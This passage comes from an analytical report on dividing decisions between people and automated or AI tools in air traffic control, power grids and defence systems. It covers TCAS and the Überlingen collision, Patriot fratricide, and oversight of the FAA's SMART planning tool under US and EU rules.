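| Protect those already committed | Find runways for the aircraft | Use stored plans for flights already on their way | Bring down the aircraft in the air |
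| Use the simplest reliable means | Short radio calls, and a river in plain view | Plans typed in by hand | The radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked |
| Share the changed plan | Calls to LaGuardia and Teterboro | Restrictions sent through EUROCONTROL | One order to every airport |

The action in the first row comes first because it takes longest to have an effect. The controller handling flight 1549 stopped LaGuardia's departures before he knew whether the aircraft could come back. If it could, he would need an empty runway within two minutes, and asking at the last moment would be too late. An unnecessary stop would only delay a few airliners slightly.

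Sharing a plan includes updating computers to match what people have decided. The FAA told all en-route centres to extend their "flight plan drop times", after which they delete the plans of flights that have not left, to 240 minutes, according to FOX 4's *Nationwide ground stop affecting passengers at DFW Airport, Love Field*. Without the extension, airlines would have had to refile plans for thousands of waiting flights, and the FAA's computers would have had to process them all just as the network recovered.

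People can also end up with conflicting plans. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, after one crew received opposite instructions from a controller and from onboard equipment. A planning tool creates some of the same danger if it keeps displaying its old proposals after a controller has switched to a simpler method.

Three cases are too few to prove that this pattern is the best one, and people remember flight 1549 because it ended well. "All flights landed" is a low standard for judging the American response, since most radars and radios still worked most of the time, and nobody has published a count of how often aircraft came closer together than they should have.

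### How a planning tool could tell that its inputs had failed

An AI planner can compute a neat solution from data that stopped updating a minute ago. To avoid this, it needs to check the data before the traffic, and the three cases suggest several ways to do so.

The simplest check is the age of each piece of data. An aircraft at 450 knots flies 5 nautical miles, the whole separation minimum, in 40 seconds. If the last radar report is that old and the aircraft may have turned since, a plan based on it is unreliable. The planner should calculate the age from the time of measurement, because a network delay can make an old report look new.

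Missing data are harder to notice than old data because a list of flights can be empty either when the data are missing or when there is no traffic. If the British failure had gone on with no manual entry and no limits on traffic, a planner that relied on flight plans would have received fewer and fewer of them after 12:30. It might then have proposed short cuts through sectors that were full. The remedy is to have the planner compare the number of plans it receives with the number it would normally receive. Suppose plans normally arrive at random, at an average of 5 a minute. The chance of a minute with none is then *e*⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, and the chance of three such minutes in a row is *e*⁻¹⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. Three minutes without a plan in the middle of the day would almost certainly mean that something had broken.

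An intermittent fault affects many aircraft at once, which harmless gaps usually don't, so a planner could detect it even though the data neither stops nor is consistently old. Suppose a sector has 20 aircraft, each sending a radar report every six seconds, and each report has a 2% chance of going missing harmlessly. By chance alone, five or more would go missing in the same update about once every two days. If the gaps are independent, that would happen in two updates running less than once a century. A planner that treated this pattern as a fault could therefore detect one from 12 seconds of data with very few false alarms. In practice the gaps are not fully independent, so the threshold would have to be higher.

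The planner can also check its forecasts against what happens. If its one-minute position forecasts are usually accurate to within half a mile, and the errors for most aircraft suddenly grow in the same direction, the wind data or the radar feed is probably wrong. If only one aircraft deviates from its forecast, the data are probably fine and something has happened on board. A planner tracking the height and speed of Flight 1549, for example, could have detected within seconds that it had stopped climbing, but not why.

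The planner also needs information on whether anyone can carry out its plan. On 13 November a controller might have had good radar but no working radio frequency. A coordinated set of four clearances is dangerous if the radio fails after the second. A planner would need the status of every frequency and data link, and some sign that each pilot had received the last instruction. When that information is missing, it should propose only clearances that are each safe on their own.

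Backups need checking as well. In September 2026 a circuit failed at an American facility, and operators discovered that construction workers had severed 600 feet of the backup fibre line. Demirjian, in *Ground stop highlights chronic vulnerabilities in US air traffic system*, reports that airlines cancelled more than 430 flights. Until the first circuit failed, a planner that checked only its incoming data would have found nothing wrong. Regularly sending traffic over the backup would reveal this kind of fault.

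All of this can be done without machine learning, but it requires monitoring equipment that the American network seems to have lacked. Duffy said that L3Harris's technicians in Arkansas were not adequately equipped to watch for problems. He has promised better monitoring from the contractor and more tools for the FAA, according to CBS News' *Problems at FAA run far deeper than what was blamed for ground*.

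Once a planner has detected a fault, it has to respond in proportion. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously is sound, but the British program went too far when it stopped processing all plans because it could not read one. It could have set that plan aside, alerted a person and continued with the rest. If the data feed is faulty and many aircraft are affected, the planner should withdraw its proposals, show the time of its last good data and list the clearances that still need a follow-up. The planner therefore has to be able to distinguish a faulty item from a faulty feed.

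### What people supplied, and where procedure was enough

On flight 1549, the controller's most valuable information came by voice. Radar showed an aircraft descending near several airports, but not that the captain had ruled out LaGuardia, considered Teterboro and then ruled that out too. A planning program without access to the radio would have kept recommending runways after the captain had rejected them all, though perhaps with better estimates of glide distance. Speech recognition could supply some of this information, but "we're unable" is useful only to a program that can identify which proposal the pilot is refusing and infer what else the refusal rules out.

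People also changed their priorities. A controller who normally tries to keep LaGuardia's departures moving decided within seconds that they no longer mattered. During the 2026 ground stop, officials exempted medical flights, critical cargo and law enforcement. Designers could write such exemptions into an objective function in advance, and the FAA probably had most of them in its procedures already. Designers would find it harder to anticipate every case, such as which of two aircraft is carrying medicine that somebody needs tonight.

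The crew improvised by landing on the river, which a program that searched only a list of runways could not have found. They also had to improvise with the checklist. It was meant for a double engine failure at cruising height, with many minutes to work through it, and the crew finished only the first part. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, earlier than he would have by following the checklist. The NTSB credited this with keeping electrical power on and the aircraft's flight-control protections working during the ditching.

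Much of what went right on these three days was routine. In 2026 the FAA used a measure that its manuals had described for years, and staff at every airport knew what it meant. At Texarkana, a small airport on the border of Texas and Arkansas, a local news site's receiver logged no departures for almost three hours while private and medical flights continued to land, according to TXK Today's *Texarkana flight to DFW still at the gate as FAA halts departures*. Nobody there had to devise a response to the router problem 100 miles away. In Britain, the stored plans gave NATS a four-hour buffer without anyone making a decision.

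Standard rules are especially useful when people cannot talk. Under US rules, a pilot who loses radio contact in cloud follows the last route the controller assigned. The pilot flies at the highest of the last assigned altitude, the altitude the controller said to expect and the minimum altitude for that part of the route. A pilot in clear weather should stay in it and land as soon as practicable. These rules let the controller predict what the aircraft will do and move others out of its way, which would be harder if each pilot made up a plan, however good.

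A fixed procedure might also have worked better than the technician's judgement at the start of the American outage. Bedford testified that technicians had already tried and failed to install the Arkansas router in October. On 13 November the router again had trouble joining the network, and a technician who did not know about the faulty fibre line went ahead with the installation. The technician had reason to think the risk was small, because L3Harris had completed 68 earlier installations without incident, according to a senator. If Bedford's account is right, a rule to disconnect any router that would not configure normally could have prevented the outage without the technician needing to know what was wrong with the line.

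## Which decisions are left to machines because people are too slow

A rule to disconnect any router that misbehaves still needs a technician to notice the problem and unplug the router. Some events are over before a person could notice and respond, so engineers let a machine decide. People set up the machine beforehand and deal with the results.

The usual principle is to compare the time left before the harm is done with the time a person needs to notice the event, decide and act. Suppose two airliners at the same level will collide in 35 seconds. With the typical response times given earlier, 12 to 18 seconds for the controller and about 20 for the pilots, the aircraft have at most 3 seconds to move. If the pilots responded in 8 seconds, they would have 9 to 15 seconds, enough to climb roughly 190 to 340 feet. An order sent straight to the pilots avoids the controller's delay.

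| Time the event allows | Event | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.1 s | Short circuit on a power line | Disconnects the line | Set the trigger beforehand |
| 15–35 s | Two aircraft about to collide | Orders a climb or descent | Pilots carry it out |
| About 1 minute | Apparent missile approaching a Patriot battery | Classifies it and proposes or starts an attack | The crew can stop the attack |
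| 10–30 minutes | Overloaded power line | Forecasts the flows, may suggest a remedy | Operators choose the remedy |
| 30 minutes or more, by design | Reactor accident | Shuts the reactor down and cools it | Operators diagnose the fault, then act |

### How TCAS gives an order in time

The onboard equipment that orders pilots to climb or descend is TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It works independently of air traffic control. According to the FAA, it queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, the same devices that answer ground radar, and obtains each aircraft's distance and height from the replies. Repeated replies show how quickly the distance is shrinking. TCAS then estimates the time to closest approach, which engineers call tau:

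tau (seconds) = 3,600 × distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots)

The head-on aircraft in the earlier example close at 900 knots, so tau is 48 seconds when they are 12 miles apart and 35 seconds when they are 8.75 miles apart. At cruising heights, a tau of 48 seconds triggers a warning and a tau of 35 seconds triggers an order.

| Height | Warning | Order | Height difference TCAS aims for |
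|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 300 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 350 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 600 ft |

Longer thresholds would give more protection but also more needless alerts, especially near airports, where aircraft normally fly closer together.

Tau is misleading when two aircraft approach each other slowly. At a closing speed of 60 knots, an aircraft 1 mile away has a tau of one minute, yet a slight turn could bring it much closer within seconds. TCAS therefore also uses a fixed distance, 1.1 miles for an order at cruising height. It applies similar tests to height and gives an order only if the aircraft fail on both distance and height.

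All TCAS orders are vertical. The program calculates the effect of a climb and of a descent, assuming the pilot starts within 5 seconds and reaches 1,500 feet per minute. Over 35 seconds, that moves one aircraft about 710 feet, which exceeds the 600-foot target. If the pilot takes 15 seconds to start, the aircraft moves only about 460 feet. TCAS avoids sending one aircraft through the other's altitude where it can, and it normally picks the mildest order that will be enough.

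If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages once a second. Usually one unit identifies the threat slightly earlier and selects a direction, and its message restricts the other unit to the opposite direction. Occasionally both select the same direction, such as a climb, at the same moment. The unit with the higher transponder address then reverses its selection. The address has nothing to do with the traffic, but this rule resolves the conflict at once because both units apply it.

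The successor to TCAS, ACAS X, replaces many of the hand-written rules with a table that engineers compute in advance. They model how two aircraft might move, including pilots who respond late, and give each outcome a penalty, which is much larger for a near-collision than for an unnecessary alert or a reversed order. A computer then works backwards from the closest approach to find the order with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. In flight, the equipment estimates where the aircraft probably are and uses the table to choose the order. A regulation from the European Union (2025) lets larger turbine aeroplanes carry one version, ACAS Xa, instead of the current TCAS.

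### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided over southern Germany, and all 71 people on board died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators BFU, reconstructs the last minutes from radar, radio and flight recorders.

One controller in Zurich was handling all of the centre's airspace while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians working on the computers had switched off the main telephone lines and put the radar into a fallback mode without the visual conflict alert, which would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision. He also had to guide a delayed Airbus to a small airport, using a second workstation and a second frequency, and the backup telephone for calling that airport did not work.

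| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | An alert warns a controller in Karlsruhe, who cannot reach Zurich by telephone |
| 103 | Last moment for an instruction that would keep the required separation with a normal descent |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend 1,000 feet quickly |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
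| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction and gives the wrong position for the Boeing |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller took almost eight seconds to tell the Tupolev's crew to descend, and the TCAS order to climb came as he finished. The Tupolev's pilot had just pushed the nose down. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out the order to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's captain obeyed his own TCAS order to descend, so both aircraft descended.

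Instructions from either TCAS or the controller alone would have prevented the collision. EUROCONTROL's simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have been enough if TCAS had not reacted.

| Tupolev | Boeing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs, as TCAS orders | Descends, as TCAS orders | They miss |
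| Descends, as the controller orders | Stays level | They miss |
| Descends, as the controller orders | Descends, as TCAS orders | They collide |

The controller could not see the contradiction. His radar picture updated every 12 seconds and first showed the Boeing's descent 8 seconds before the collision. By then he had seen the Tupolev start to descend, thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus.

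The rules did not help the Tupolev crew either. International procedures let pilots use their "best judgement" to resolve a conflict. The airline's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order, but it also described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions. The danger was already known when the collision happened. EUROCONTROL was then preparing *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which described five encounters in which an inadequate response to TCAS had reduced safety. In one, a controller had given an instruction opposite to the TCAS order.

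### Why a fixed priority can beat judgement

The BFU recommended that pilots obey TCAS whatever the controller tells them. The UK CAA's current rule, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the system's order immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Under FAA rules, once a crew reports that it is following an order, the controller must not contradict the order and is not responsible for separating that aircraft until the manoeuvre is over.

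One argument for giving TCAS priority is that its information is better than the controller's. According to FlightGlobal, a controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate than TCAS, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

The better argument for following TCAS would hold even if the controller's information were just as good. The safe choice for each crew depends on what the other crew does, and neither has time to ask, but a fixed rule lets each predict the other. If crews who judge every case for themselves depart from the TCAS order one time in ten, at least one crew will depart from it in 19% of encounters between two such crews. *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* points out that a single pilot who climbs when TCAS indicates a descent completely defeats the avoidance logic.

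TCAS is sometimes wrong, so the rule will sometimes make a crew follow a bad order. Safety studies that the FAA cites found that TCAS would cause some near-collisions, but that the total would be less than a tenth of what it would be without TCAS. A crew that could reliably recognise the bad orders would do better than the rule, but that is hard to do in a few seconds without knowing the other crew's intentions.

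Aviation authorities differ slightly on when pilots may disregard an order. The FAA's guidance lets them do so if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it. FlightGlobal reports that EUROCONTROL advises following the order even then, because the pilots may be looking at the wrong aircraft. The Überlingen collision supports the stricter advice. The Tupolev's commander had seen the Boeing, but the Tupolev's navigator thought it would pass beneath them, and the BFU judged that neither crew could have avoided the other by sight in the dark.

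The rule also depends on crews following it. Learmount describes an encounter in which a controller told a Boeing 767 crew to climb immediately, just before the onboard equipment ordered a descent. The crew climbed, and the 767 passed 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally from an Airbus. OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews, says the results of a more recent EUROCONTROL report on TCAS orders "weren't pretty". Clearer wording is part of the remedy. Some pilots who heard "adjust vertical speed" adjusted it the wrong way, so the latest version of TCAS tells them to level off.

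### Power lines, trains and reactors

When a tree or a lightning strike short-circuits a high-voltage line, protective relays detect the fault and circuit breakers disconnect the line, typically in about a tenth of a second, which is too fast for an operator to take part. The power the line was carrying then moves to neighbouring lines, which may become overloaded. Overloaded lines heat up gradually, so operators often have 10 to 30 minutes to redispatch, which means telling some power stations to produce more and others less.

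An AI assistant could help with that slower decision. Marot, Rozier and colleagues, writing from the French grid operator RTE, argue in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) that operators face more information, uncertainty and applications than current supervision can handle. They propose a more unified interface and an assistant that exchanges information with the operator. The European project AI4REALNET is working on assistants for grids, railways and air traffic, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) draws on research from all three. The first paper offers a vision and the second a framework, so neither is evidence that operators choose better remedies with such help.

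Railways divide the work in a similar way. Automatic protection brakes a train that passes a red signal, and dispatchers choose which delayed train goes first. Dispatchers can usually take a few minutes to decide because the trains can wait.

Nuclear engineers often apply the principle in reverse, slowing the event down so that people can keep up. Many plant designs require no operator action for an initial period after an accident begins, often 30 minutes. The American AP1000 reactor extends this to 72 hours. Operators need the time to find out what has happened, because a wrong action in the first few minutes can be worse than none. At Three Mile Island in 1979, automatic pumps began to feed cooling water into the reactor. Within about five minutes the operators cut the flow because a misleading reading suggested that the system was too full, and much of the core later melted. A design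 that required no early action would not have stopped them from intervening, so operators also need training in when to leave automatic systems alone.

### A veto with about a minute to use it

The American Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies what the radar detects, and the crew can let it attack automatically or keep the final decision. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

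In March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Tornado had not answered the battery's electronic identification signal. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they lacked the communications equipment that would have told them more about the surrounding air traffic. In April, another battery shot down an American Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

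The Patriot crew had a minute, longer than the 35 seconds that TCAS allows, but their task was harder. Pilots only have to carry out a TCAS order, while the crew had to find evidence that the machine was wrong, and the main evidence on their screen came from the same machine. Waiting was also dangerous, because a real missile would have hit the battery. Yet the inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so a short delay might have saved it.

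The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later attributed part of the problem to Patriot's largely automatic procedures, which suited a heavy missile attack but not the war in Iraq. In about a month, there were nine ballistic missile attacks and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

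### When the machine meets something its designers did not expect

The main objection to dividing decisions between people and machines by speed is that a machine's speed is an advantage only in the situations it was designed for. In other situations, it can make the wrong decision before anyone can intervene, as the Patriot missile system illustrates.

The same problem arose with TCAS over Überlingen. TCAS could reverse an order if one crew disobeyed, but its designers had set strict conditions so that it would not keep changing its orders. For example, the aircraft that was originally lower already had to be more than 100 feet above the other. The Boeing and the Tupolev were both descending and did not meet the conditions. TCAS instead ordered the Boeing to descend faster, which brought it closer to the Tupolev's height. According to the BFU, engineers had already developed a modification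 that would have reversed the orders and separated the aircraft if the Boeing crew had responded. The FAA dates the approval of the version with improved reversals to June 2008, six years after the collision.

Power grids are a third case. On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio measured high current and low voltage on a line and disconnected it as though there were a short circuit, but the cause was a badly overloaded grid. The failure spread within minutes and cut off about 50 million people. Operators could have prevented this by cutting some customers' supply earlier, but their alarm software had failed and they did not realise how serious the situation was.

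In Ohio and over Überlingen, fast machines took over after slower human control had already failed. They are built for this, but it means they often act when something else is wrong and have to handle data or behaviour that their designers considered unlikely.

The best reply to the objection is that people can set limits in advance, when they have time to think. TCAS stops ordering descents when an aircraft is below about 1,100 feet above the ground, and stops giving any orders below about 1,000 feet. Ground-proximity warnings take precedence over its orders. Engineers can also revise the limits as they learn. Early analysis suggested that aircraft would need to move less than 300 feet vertically to follow an order in nine out of ten cases. In service, they often moved much further and disrupted controllers' traffic, so engineers changed the logic to give fewer orders and require smaller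 deviations.

Limits on a machine do not cover cases that nobody foresaw or those in which the machine cannot measure what matters. For example, a limit that forbids firing on friendly aircraft does not protect one whose identification signal fails. Two sets of limits can also conflict. TCAS and the controller each had a workable way to separate the aircraft over Überlingen, but no clear and consistent rule covered the case in which both acted. Limits can also go out of date when people move a machine to a different setting, as they did with Patriot.

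Testing reduces these gaps but cannot close them. Engineers ran TCAS through millions of simulated encounters and tried it on airliners for thousands of hours. They could test it so thoroughly partly because it orders only a few rates of climb or descent and needs few kinds of data. A planner for a whole sector has far more options and needs far more data, so its speed alone is a poor reason to let it act unchecked. For the last two minutes before a conflict, a small set of thoroughly tested manoeuvres would be easier to justify than a complete plan. The designers would also have to fix the moment at which the machine takes over, which over Überlingen came while the controller was still speaking, and make sure that the controller and the pilots know when it has taken over.

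## Who has authority over the decision, and who answers for it

Operators can have the right to refuse a plan without a realistic chance of using it. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado could have stopped the attack, but they had about a minute and little evidence beyond the software's classification. A law, a licence or a manual can give a role formal authority, which is the right to decide, without giving it real control, which is the ability to change the outcome. Investigators and courts can look up who had formal authority, but they have to work out who had real control, so the wrong person may answer for the result.

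### What real control requires

Gaube and colleagues set out five conditions for effective oversight, three for monitoring the software and two for intervening. The relevant information must be available, and the person must notice it and interpret it correctly. The person must also be able to act, which takes permission, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation. The action must also be feasible, meaning it would address the problem and there is still time to take it.

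In the earlier example, software proposes a descent to 30,000 feet through the level of crossing traffic. The information is available if the display shows the minimum descent rate. The controller also has to notice that figure while handling 15 other aircraft, and know how often aircraft descend more slowly than forecast. She is able to act if her centre lets her refuse the plan without reprimanding her for the delay. Refusing is feasible only while she can still stop the aircraft at 34,000 feet.

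The controller has real control only when all five conditions hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each one holds in 90% of the cases in which a plan is bad, given that the earlier ones hold, the controller has real control in 59% of those cases (0.9⁵). If plans usually arrive too late, so that feasibility drops to 20%, the figure falls to 13%. Raising the first condition to 100% with a perfect display would then increase the figure only to about 15%.

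The framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Its developers tried it on paper in four fields, but did not measure whether control rooms that meet the conditions catch more errors.

### Three layers of oversight in air traffic control

In their air traffic example, Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers:

| Layer | Who | What they can do | Evidence they use |
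|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and their supervisors | Override advice, switch off a faulty tool, move work between sectors | Alerts, radar, flight strips |
| Systemic | Experienced controllers, safety engineers, developers | Correct or retrain the software, change where controllers use it | Replays, and logs of refused advice, wind estimates and route calculations |
| Compliance | Auditors and safety assurance staff | Demand evidence, order corrections, suspend a system | Audits and incident reports |

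The systemic layer can find faults that individual controllers would miss. Suppose one plan in 200 assumes that a certain aircraft type climbs faster than it does. A controller who judges 50 plans a shift sees this once every four shifts on average and may think nothing of it. A centre with 100 such shifts a day has about 25 cases a day, but the pattern will be noticed only if somebody collects them.

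Duties can also be neglected when it is unclear which of two people holds them. Gaube and colleagues list unclear responsibilities between controller and supervisor as a risk, and a similar problem arose with two designated overseers in their hiring example. A controller might assume that the supervisor would have switched off an unreliable tool, while the supervisor assumes that controllers would have complained about it. The centre can prevent this by deciding in advance who switches off the tool and what evidence they need to do so.

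The example describes how a well-run organisation should work, so it is optimistic in places. It gives controllers the authority to override advice immediately and lists heavy workload as a risk, but sets no limit on how many plans one person can oversee. In the example, new software often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before it goes into service. That is a sensible minimum, but limited evidence of safety. If the software produces 4,000 plans in that time without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as about one in 1,300 plans, at the 95% confidence level.

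### How SMART's recommendations reach controllers

These conditions can be compared with SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), the FAA's planning tool for traffic managers, which is in daily use. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced on 22 June that the FAA had chosen the company Air Space Intelligence to supply it. The contract, worth about $875 million over 12 years, also covers a new traffic-flow system that collects flight plans, airline schedules and aircraft positions. SMART works within that system.

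SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, airline schedules, flight paths, airport capacity and the number of controllers on duty. It predicts where congestion will form and recommends different routes or departure times. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford has said that none of the agency's facilities has a unified view of the whole national airspace (OPB, *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, 2026). SMART uses predictive machine learning, not generative AI (Davis, *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*). It is therefore unlikely to invent facts as chatbots do, but its forecasts can still be wrong.

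Specialists at a Washington operations centre staffed around the clock first review each recommendation. They send it to the FAA's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes it to the local facilities. Managers at those facilities decide whether to use it, AVweb reports. Controllers handle the aircraft that arrive on the new routes and remain responsible for separation.

Bedford told Congress about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport to divert. According to MeriTalk, he said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. The FAA could test this by replaying that day and giving SMART only the data available at each moment.

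### What the FAA's figures show

SMART started around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026 and expanded nationally on 10 November. AVweb reports that by then the FAA credited it with new routes for 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day, and a total saving of 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons.

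Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026) reports that the FAA did not explain how it had calculated the savings or what it had compared them with. It also cites Airways magazine's point that the announcement did not include how often facilities accepted the recommendations. The 180 reroutes would represent a 90% acceptance rate if there were 200 recommendations, but only 9% if there were 2,000. A high rate could mean that the advice was good or that managers approved it without proper scrutiny. To tell which, the FAA would have to examine what happened after refusals as well as acceptances.

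Saving time on one flight may delay another, for example if the first takes the second's place in the landing queue, so the total delay across all flights would be a better measure. Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* mentions a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes, but that is more than four times the average saving, so it is weak evidence about other flights.

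CAPA – Centre for Aviation's *US FAA Administrator* reports that Bedford also said three competing suppliers had each built a model of the airspace that was accurate at "about a 96% confidence level". This figure presumably describes how closely the simulated traffic matched real traffic. It does not measure how many of the recommendations are good.

### Which human decides

Phillip Buckendorf, the chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, told KUNR that "the machine never makes a decision" and that the human operator is the judge. This matches the FAA's account of formal authority. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* reports that FAA staff review every recommendation and that local leaders can reject it. But the people who can reject a recommendation usually don't handle its effects themselves.

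| Condition | Manager at a local facility | Controller in the sector |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Receives the recommendation | Works with separate equipment, so may see only the new route |
| Person notices it | Likely, with hours to look | Perhaps only when the traffic arrives |
| Person interprets it correctly | Depends on training in SMART | Depends on being told why the traffic changed |
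| Person is able to act | Can reject it | Can change a route for safety, but not reject the plan beforehand |
| Action is feasible | Easy before departure | Harder once the aircraft are in the sector |

Bedford's main reassurance is that SMART is separate from the equipment that controllers use. This is a safeguard because radar and radios should keep working if the tool fails. But SMART's reroutes still affect the traffic that controllers handle. Suppose they send eight extra aircraft around a storm and through one sector within 20 minutes. The sector's controller has full authority to separate the aircraft but had no say in the decision to send them there. Traffic managers could overload a sector this way long before AI, but a tool that recommends reroutes across the country could do it more often.

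Adding reviewers may also protect less than it appears to. If three reviewers each independently catch 60% of bad recommendations, only 6.4% get through. But if the second and third assume the first has checked properly, and each catches only 10% of the bad recommendations that reach them, 32% get through, which is only slightly better than the 40% that would get past the first reviewer alone.

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had not been involved in the "design, testing, or implementation of SMART". WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* reports that the union therefore declined to judge the tool's effect on its members. Controllers know which sectors are already difficult on a stormy afternoon, and the FAA could have used that knowledge in testing. The union's statement is not, however, evidence that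 SMART is unsafe.

### Lawmakers' objections and the FAA's replies

On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress sent the FAA a letter asking it to suspend SMART until it had answered questions about safety tests, training and oversight. They had heard that some frontline workers learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. April McClain Delaney, one of the letter's leaders, asked the FAA to explain "who is accountable when something goes wrong".

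Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the GAO to audit SMART and the traffic-flow system it belongs to. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that they wanted the GAO to examine the FAA's risk assessments, performance standards and training. They also asked why the FAA had started in such congested airspace. The GAO gives priority to requests from committee leaders, two of whom signed this one, but its audits usually take many months.

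The FAA expanded SMART nationwide 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, before any such audit could produce findings. In a third letter, on 24 November, lawmakers asked what evidence justified the expansion and what would happen if the software failed. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause of the November outage.

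The table compares the main questions with officials' public replies up to Bedford's testimony on 1 December:

| Question | Officials' reply | What the reply leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Did tests justify the expansion? | Phased testing came first, and airspace users wanted to try SMART on other routes | The benchmarks and results |
| Did staff have enough training? | Training came before the expansion | Who received it, and how much |
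| Could SMART interfere with separation? | It is separate from controllers' equipment | Its effect on traffic in each sector |
| Who watches over safety? | A safety officer works within the project | An independent check |

Representative Hank Johnson asked Bedford what benchmarks SMART had to meet before expansion, and Bedford did not name any. Johnson worried that the FAA was starting to "confuse speed with progress", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026).

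There is a reasonable case for expanding a planning tool earlier than one that separates aircraft, because its errors are more likely to cause delays than collisions, people have time to review its advice, and wider use provides more data. But without a published pass mark, nobody outside the agency can tell whether the tool passed. Bedford also said the FAA was validating SMART with airlines. Airlines can confirm that a route saves fuel, but controllers are better placed to notice that it overloads a sector.

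### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, refuse or reverse a recommendation, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties nearly match the five conditions above, but the law cannot guarantee that a controller will have enough time.

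The Act applies to aviation mostly indirectly. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, but not air traffic control. For AI safety components under EU aviation law, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. Article 14 could therefore apply directly to an AI safety component of a power grid, while the requirements for a tool that proposes clearances would depend on those aviation rules. The Act also applies mostly indirectly to railway equipment.

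The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed its own scale, which classifies AI systems by how they share work with people. The air traffic examples here do not come from EASA and match its scale only approximately.

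| EASA level | How people and software share the work | Air traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, assistance | Software helps gather and analyse information | Conflict detection |
| 1B, assistance | Software helps a person choose | An advisory |
| 2A, teaming | Software carries out tasks under a person's direction | Sending clearances that the controller has picked |
| 2B, teaming | Software decides and acts under supervision | Separating some of the aircraft in a sector |
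| 3A, advanced automation | Software acts alone unless an alert calls a person in | Separating simple night traffic |
| 3B, advanced automation | Software acts without human supervision | A fully automatic sector |

On this scale, the person keeps full authority at levels 1 and 2A and partial authority at 2B. But the levels don't measure how much control the person has in practice. In the head-on example, if the software proposes a turn after two minutes, the controller has 13 seconds to judge it. The proposal is still a level 1B advisory, and the controller has full formal authority.

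EASA published its first proposal for detailed AI specifications in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and focuses on software that learns from data. The coded rules of thumb in ARGOS's solver would fall outside that focus, although a controller has to judge a plan the same way whichever method produced it. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the specifications to particular fields of aviation. The specifications are not binding until EASA adopts them and the rules for those fields refer to them.

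### What the FAA requires

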